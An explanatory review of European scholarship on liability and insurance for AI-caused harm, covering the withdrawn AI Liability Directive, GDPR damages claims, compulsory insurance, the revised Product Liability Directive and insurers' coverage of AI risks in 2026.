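In *Does the EU Need an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive?*, Li and Faure (2025) consider the case for European liability rules on AI weak. They rely on the economics of federalism, which studies what level of government should make a rule. A classic idea in this field, from the economist Charles Tiebout, is that people can choose among places that offer different combinations of taxes and services. Li and Faure argue that the existing mix of national liability laws may satisfy local preferences better than a single European law would.

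Differences between national laws are therefore not enough to justify replacing them. Li and Schütte had already named two better reasons, which are cross-border harm and the risk that countries will weaken their rules to attract business. That risk seems limited here, because the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a tort claim. A country that weakened its rules to attract AI developers would mainly reduce protection for its own residents, and the developers would still face stricter rules for harm they caused elsewhere.

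That same principle makes the present system expensive for a company selling across the EU, because it must learn the law of every country where its product might cause damage. Li and Faure's argument is strongest if national liability laws reflect what people want. Some differences may only reflect legal history, and few people move to another country because of its tort law.

They use their argument to explain the withdrawal. It helps explain why agreement was difficult, since countries with different preferences will want different rules. However, the Commission did not say common rules were unjustified, and it left open the possibility of proposing new ones.

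### What data protection law offers

The woman's best chance of compensation is under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 82 lets people claim for material and non-material damage when someone infringes the regulation, so it can cover pure economic loss.

Li commented in 2023 on the EU Court of Justice's first major ruling on such claims, Case C-300/21. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, and a man it linked to a party sought €1,000 for the upset this caused him. The Court held that claimants must show actual damage, not just an infringement, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. National law determines the amount, provided that it treats these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult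 to obtain.

In Li's terms, the Court distinguished the infringement from the harm and recognised even minor harm as damage. People with the same distress may still receive different amounts of compensation in different countries.

The woman must first find an infringement. The GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 case about a credit assessment, the Court ruled that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the explanation shows that the bank used someone else's debts by mistake, and she would otherwise have got the loan, she can claim the €900 and compensation for her distress. If the bank's only breach was failing to explain the score, that breach did not cause the refusal, and she could claim at most for the distress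 of not getting an explanation. If the bank used accurate data lawfully and explained the score properly, the GDPR gives her no compensation, even if the refusal harmed her.

### Sorting AI systems by the harm they cause

In *Developing a harm-based approach to understand digital vulnerability*, Li and Heine (2026) look at people's vulnerability after something has gone wrong, which they think scholars have neglected in favour of preventing risks. They identify four obstacles to a remedy in tort: harm that may be difficult to identify, pure economic loss, non-material damage that is hard to quantify, and federalism. They propose using these obstacles to reclassify AI systems by the nature of the harm they may cause, rather than by level of risk as the AI Act does.

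The difference matters because two high-risk systems can leave their victims in very different positions. A patient injured by a surgical robot has a visible injury and medical bills. The loan applicant may face all four obstacles: she may never learn that the score was wrong, her financial loss is purely economic, her distress has no market price, and her rights depend on where she lives. With a classification by harm, policymakers would see that easing proof may be enough for the patient, while the applicant needs something besides tort law. Li and Heine want the classification to help policymakers develop such additional mechanisms.

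Of the four, only federalism concerns who makes the rules rather than what the victim has suffered. It is also in tension with Li's article with Faure, which treats national differences as a reason to leave liability law alone. The two positions are compatible if the benefits of local choice outweigh the losses to victims in less generous countries, or if another source of compensation can make up the difference. Li suggested such a source in his 2022 blog post. He thought it unwise to harmonise tort damage at that stage, and proposed separate compensation schemes for non-material harm if adapting tort law proved too difficult.

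## Whether AI risks can be insured, and when insurance should be compulsory

Even when the law gives a victim a right to compensation, the liable party may not have the money to pay it. In their 2022 article on insurance, Faure and Li use the example of a robot that serves food in an expensive restaurant. If the robot collapses, breaks the dishes and ruins the carpet, the owner can recover the loss of his own property through first-party insurance. If the plates land on a guest, burning her and spoiling her Chanel dress, the owner may owe her damages, which are covered by third-party insurance, also called liability insurance.

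How much insurance the owner wants depends on how large the loss could be compared with his assets. He can probably afford new plates and a carpet, so he may carry that risk himself or buy excess cover, which pays only for losses above, say, €100,000. Serious burns could cost more than he owns, but he needs liability insurance for them only if he would be liable. The guest's claim would probably be against the developer if badly designed software caused the collapse, and against the owner if he had ignored the instructions.

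### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer takes on similar risks from many customers, so it can predict its total claims better than any one customer can predict their own losses. The actuarially fair premium is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a robot has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a €500,000 injury, the fair premium is €500 a year.

Insurers usually estimate these figures from past claims, but new technologies have few. An insurer that is unsure of the odds may charge more because of this uncertainty, which economists call "insurer ambiguity". An owner who thinks his robot is safe may then find the price unreasonable.

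Legal uncertainty makes AI risks even harder to insure, because accident statistics are not enough if nobody knows who will be liable for what. Faure and Li worried that two changes under discussion in the EU at the time would expose insurers to losses they could hardly predict. The first was compensation for significant immaterial harm, such as discrimination by an online advertising system, and the second was abolishing the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

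Insurers also face adverse selection, where people with higher risks are more likely to buy insurance. If an insurer cannot tell careful restaurants from careless ones, it has to charge them all an average price. The careful ones may then leave, which raises the average risk of those who stay. Another problem is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. Insurers can respond by charging riskier customers more, raising premiums after a claim or leaving customers with part of the loss. To set prices by risk, they need to know how their customers behave, and Faure and Li expect that information to be expensive for digital risks.

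### The earlier work on 3D printing

In *Risk shifting in the context of 3D printing*, Faure and Li (2020) had already applied these conditions to the liability of people who design and print objects. They argued that legal uncertainty, adverse selection and moral hazard could make this liability uninsurable, and considered whether new insurance technology, especially blockchain, might help.

Li explains this reasoning in detail in his thesis. A traditional factory cannot easily switch to a different kind of product, so its insurer knows roughly what it makes. Someone with a 3D printer can switch at little cost, so an insurer may end up charging the same premium to people with very different risks. Many people who make products this way are new to the business and have no claims record. Li writes that an insurer might have to put a camera in every customer's room to monitor them properly,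 which would be far too expensive and invade their privacy.

Causation is also a problem because tens or hundreds of people may contribute to one object. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the whole loss from any one of those responsible. One contributor's insurer may therefore have to pay for the mistakes of uninsured strangers in other countries, with little hope of getting the money back.

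Li suggests that insurers ask about the printing method, the customer's education and what the object is for. But he thinks first-party insurance for consumers would often work better than liability insurance for designers and printers. Consumers can choose how much cover they need, and the contract usually fixes the amount, so the insurer knows its exposure.

Some of these difficulties also apply to AI. A company can use one general-purpose model to write advertisements and to answer medical questions, two uses with very different risks. But AI systems can record what they do, so an insurer could check a customer's logs instead of installing a camera.

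### When cover should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory insurance is that the liable party may be unable to pay full compensation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has €1 million in assets and runs an AI system with a 1% chance each year of causing €10 million of harm. The expected loss is €100,000 a year, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it bears only €10,000 of that loss and its potential victims bear the other €90,000.

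Suppose the firm could halve the risk by spending €30,000 a year. This would reduce the expected harm by €50,000 but save the firm only €5,000, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. It also wouldn't want to pay a fair premium of €100,000 for full cover when it has only €1 million to protect. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

If the law requires €10 million of cover, the victims get paid. The firm must also pay the premium to run the system, so it will stop running the system if doing so is worth less than the premium. If the insurer halves the premium for firms that take the precaution, the firm will spend €30,000 on it to save €50,000. Faure and Li rely on this effect when they argue that compulsory cover can prevent accidents as well as compensate victims.

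Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is €100,000 whether or not the firm takes it, and the firm loses even the small incentive it had when its own assets were at stake. Li had argued similarly about 3D printing in his thesis, where he considered compulsory insurance desirable only if insurers could control adverse selection and moral hazard. The wider debate also centres on whether insurers can control moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) includes judgment-proof firms among the market distortions that help determine whether insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard.

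Faure and Li would make insurance compulsory only where an activity may cause serious damage and the liable party may be unable to pay for it. Car accidents are their standard example, since a driver with few assets can cause terrible injuries. In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament instead proposed compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Faure and Li object that a system can be legally high-risk without creating a risk of insolvency. Recruitment software, for example, may harm applicants' dignity but is unlikely, they think, to bankrupt its operator.

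The recruitment example is less clear than it looks, because one system may screen a great many people. If 20,000 of them could each claim €1,000 for discrimination, the total of €20 million would ruin a small company. How realistic this is depends on whether the law compensates such harm and whether people actually claim. The result of the insolvency test therefore depends partly on which harms the law compensates.

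*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications in the United States.

### How a mandate should work

Faure and Li's other main objection is that Parliament considered only insurance. International conventions on nuclear liability also accept other forms of financial security, and EU guidance on carbon storage allows funds, escrow accounts and bank guarantees. If the law accepts only insurance, a system that no insurer will cover becomes illegal to operate, so insurers in effect decide which AI systems people may use.

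Alternatives to conventional insurance are common where risks are new or specialised. Large oil companies often keep reserves or set up their own insurance companies, known as captives. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but still paid enormous sums. Shipowners share their liabilities through mutual associations, and many hospitals do the same for medical malpractice. Faure and Li think mutual associations could suit hospitals whose doctors rely on AI for diagnosis, because hospitals can monitor one another and share what they learn. Self-insurance only works if the company has enough money, so someone would have to check its reserves.

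The two authors set further conditions for a mandate:

- Enough cover must be available before the duty takes effect.
- Lawmakers should decide technology by technology, on evidence of serious damage and possible insolvency.
- Victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer, which should not be able to use defences from its contract with the customer.
- If nobody can identify which AI system caused the damage, a guarantee fund may have to pay.

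They see no need to cap liability, since the law can limit the amount of compulsory cover without limiting liability. They also warn against making defendants disprove causation. A developer may be no better able than the victim to explain what an opaque system did, and the developer's insurer could have to pay for harm the system did not cause.

Parliament's proposal could have imposed the duty to insure on several parties for the same system. Faure and Li would attach the duty to one activity, as the law does with cars. A self-driving car needs insurance before it can go on the road, and a pedestrian it injures can claim from the car's insurer without working out whether the owner or the software developer was at fault. The insurer can later try to recover the money from the developer.

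Compulsory insurance works well for cars because each one is a separate, registered object. It would be harder to apply to an AI agent that runs on rented servers and works for several companies at once. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the insurance should cover the model, each copy of the agent or the business that uses it.

### What the new EU rules change

Li and Faure returned to the subject in *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), after the EU adopted the AI Act and the revised PLD. They conclude that the new rules can help insurers assess AI risks, but can also make those risks less foreseeable by adding legal and causal uncertainty, adverse selection and moral hazard. They are also concerned about very large losses and call for clear, balanced rules, according to the Geneva Association's *Special issue on Legal & Economic Issues of Digital Technologies in Insurance*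 (2025).

The benefit is easiest to see in risk assessment, because insurers can check the records and safety standards that the AI Act requires. According to the newsletter *The coverage gap*, the insurer QBE now covers fines under the Act if customers can show that they complied with its governance rules. The Act's requirements may do less to prevent adverse selection among providers of high-risk systems, since careful and careless providers alike will have the paperwork.

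The revised PLD removes some legal uncertainty by settling that software is a product, but courts still have to decide when proof is so difficult that they should presume a defect or a causal link. Because the directive covers only new products, insurers have no claims under it to learn from yet. Its presumptions are milder than the full reversal of the burden of proof that Faure and Li warned against.

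The insurance industry was more worried about the AILD. Insurance Europe, the industry federation, said in its *Updated key messages on AILD* that vague evidence rules would encourage lawsuits and deter insurers from offering cover. The federation has an interest in narrow liability, but its argument is close to Li and Faure's. The Commission's withdrawal of the AILD removed that uncertainty.

The EU largely kept the defence for undiscoverable defects and left discrimination out of the revised Product Liability Directive, so it did not adopt either of the ideas that worried Faure and Li in 2022. Both choices make product liability easier to insure but leave some victims without compensation.

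### Geistfeld's objection to strict liability

Many American tort scholars think companies selling AI should be strictly liable for the injuries it causes, because its opacity makes negligence and defects hard to prove. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that they overlook the cost of insurance. An injured person often has health insurance that covers the injury. Under strict liability, she also pays for the company's liability insurance through the price of its product, so she pays for two policies covering some of the same loss.

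If strict liability reduces a customer's expected harm by €20 a year but adds €35 to what she pays for insurance, directly and through prices, she is €15 worse off even though the product is safer. Geistfeld argues that scholars cannot assume strict liability helps victims without comparing the two amounts. He does not show that the added insurance cost will exceed the reduction in harm for AI.

This challenges the 2022 article in which Li, Faure and Havu proposed strict liability for developers, partly because developers can spread losses. It fits better with Li's thesis, where he described strict liability as a kind of compulsory insurance that consumers buy with the product. Cautious consumers then subsidise careless ones, and Li noted that this is especially unfair if the cautious ones are also poorer.

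The objection is weaker where a public health insurer pays the hospital and can then recover the money from the liable company, because only one of the two insurers ultimately bears the cost. It is also weaker for victims who have no insurance of their own.

### What insurers cover in 2026

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material. They could classify 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, slightly more than half were express cover, about a fifth were exclusions, and the rest were "silent", meaning that the policy neither clearly covers nor excludes the AI-related loss. The figure for express cover is an upper limit, because a product page may describe broader cover than the contract provides.

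Insurers offer cover for some specific problems, including copyright infringement and false statements generated by AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against model drift, the decline in a system's accuracy as real-world data changes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, ties its liability cover of up to $50 million to an audit. Faure and Li's argument for compulsory insurance depends on this sort of check.

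Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues judged to apply to 39 of the 55 threats.

They consider dependence on a few AI models to be the only really new problem for insurers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing €1 million. If all the customers use the same model, and it can only fail for everyone at once, the average cost is still €1 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and €100 million in a bad one. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this build-up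 of losses across many customers.

Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem, because the insurer could also become insolvent. It would also be hard to reconcile with Faure and Li's condition that enough cover must be available before insurance becomes compulsory. On the 2026 evidence, a mandate for all high-risk AI would not meet that condition, though a narrower one might.

The largest AI companies already struggle to buy as much cover as they want, according to Josephine Wolff of Tufts University in *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026). Some have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Faure and Li had expected firms facing new risks to turn to self-insurance, but this is much less useful to a small developer.

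In a survey of business customers published by the Geneva Association, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had serious incidents tended to be more interested in insurance. The association sees a hint of adverse selection in this, but the evidence is weak because insurers can ask about use and past incidents and charge accordingly.

Experts disagree about whether the gaps in cover will last. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", since many businesses cannot do what they cannot insure. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries are exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This comparison is a good reason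 to expect more cover for ordinary AI accidents as claims data accumulate. It is less reassuring about a failure that hits thousands of customers at once, because more data will not make those losses independent.

### When insurers use AI themselves

Insurers also use AI to assess risks and handle claims. In *Governing Algorithmic Insurance*, Marano and Li (2026) examine how the AI Act fits with two older sets of EU rules, Solvency II, which covers insurers' finances and management, and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which covers how insurance is sold. Neither was designed with algorithms in mind. Marano and Li recommend that insurers plan their compliance with all three together. They also want better coordination between national supervisors, the EU's AI Office and the EU's insurance authority (EIOPA), which have overlapping responsibilities.

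The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Navigating Europe's AI Act* (2025) explains that the AI Act generally prevents member states from making stricter or looser AI rules, while the Insurance Distribution Directive sets only a minimum. An insurer that sells policies through a chatbot in several countries may therefore face one set of AI rules and several sets of sales rules. If a country adds a requirement for automated advice, it may be unclear whether that is a permitted sales rule or a forbidden AI rule.

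In 2026, EU bodies were still working out how the AI Act applies to insurance. In April, EIOPA sent the EU institutions a proposal to clarify how the Act applies alongside insurance law. According to Lehtmets (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May, cover risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance and discuss how to treat other products, such as motor and home insurance.

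Li's 2025 chapter on automated advisers in the sale of insurance is part of the same work. Piotr Tereszkiewicz and Szymon Skalski studied these advisers in the same journal issue as Li and Faure's article. According to the Geneva Association, they found that EU law gives customers some protection but needs clearer rules on explanations, human oversight and liability. A customer who buys the wrong policy because of bad automated advice will usually suffer pure economic loss. The revised PLD does not cover that loss, so she would have to rely on contract law or the seller's duties under the IDD.
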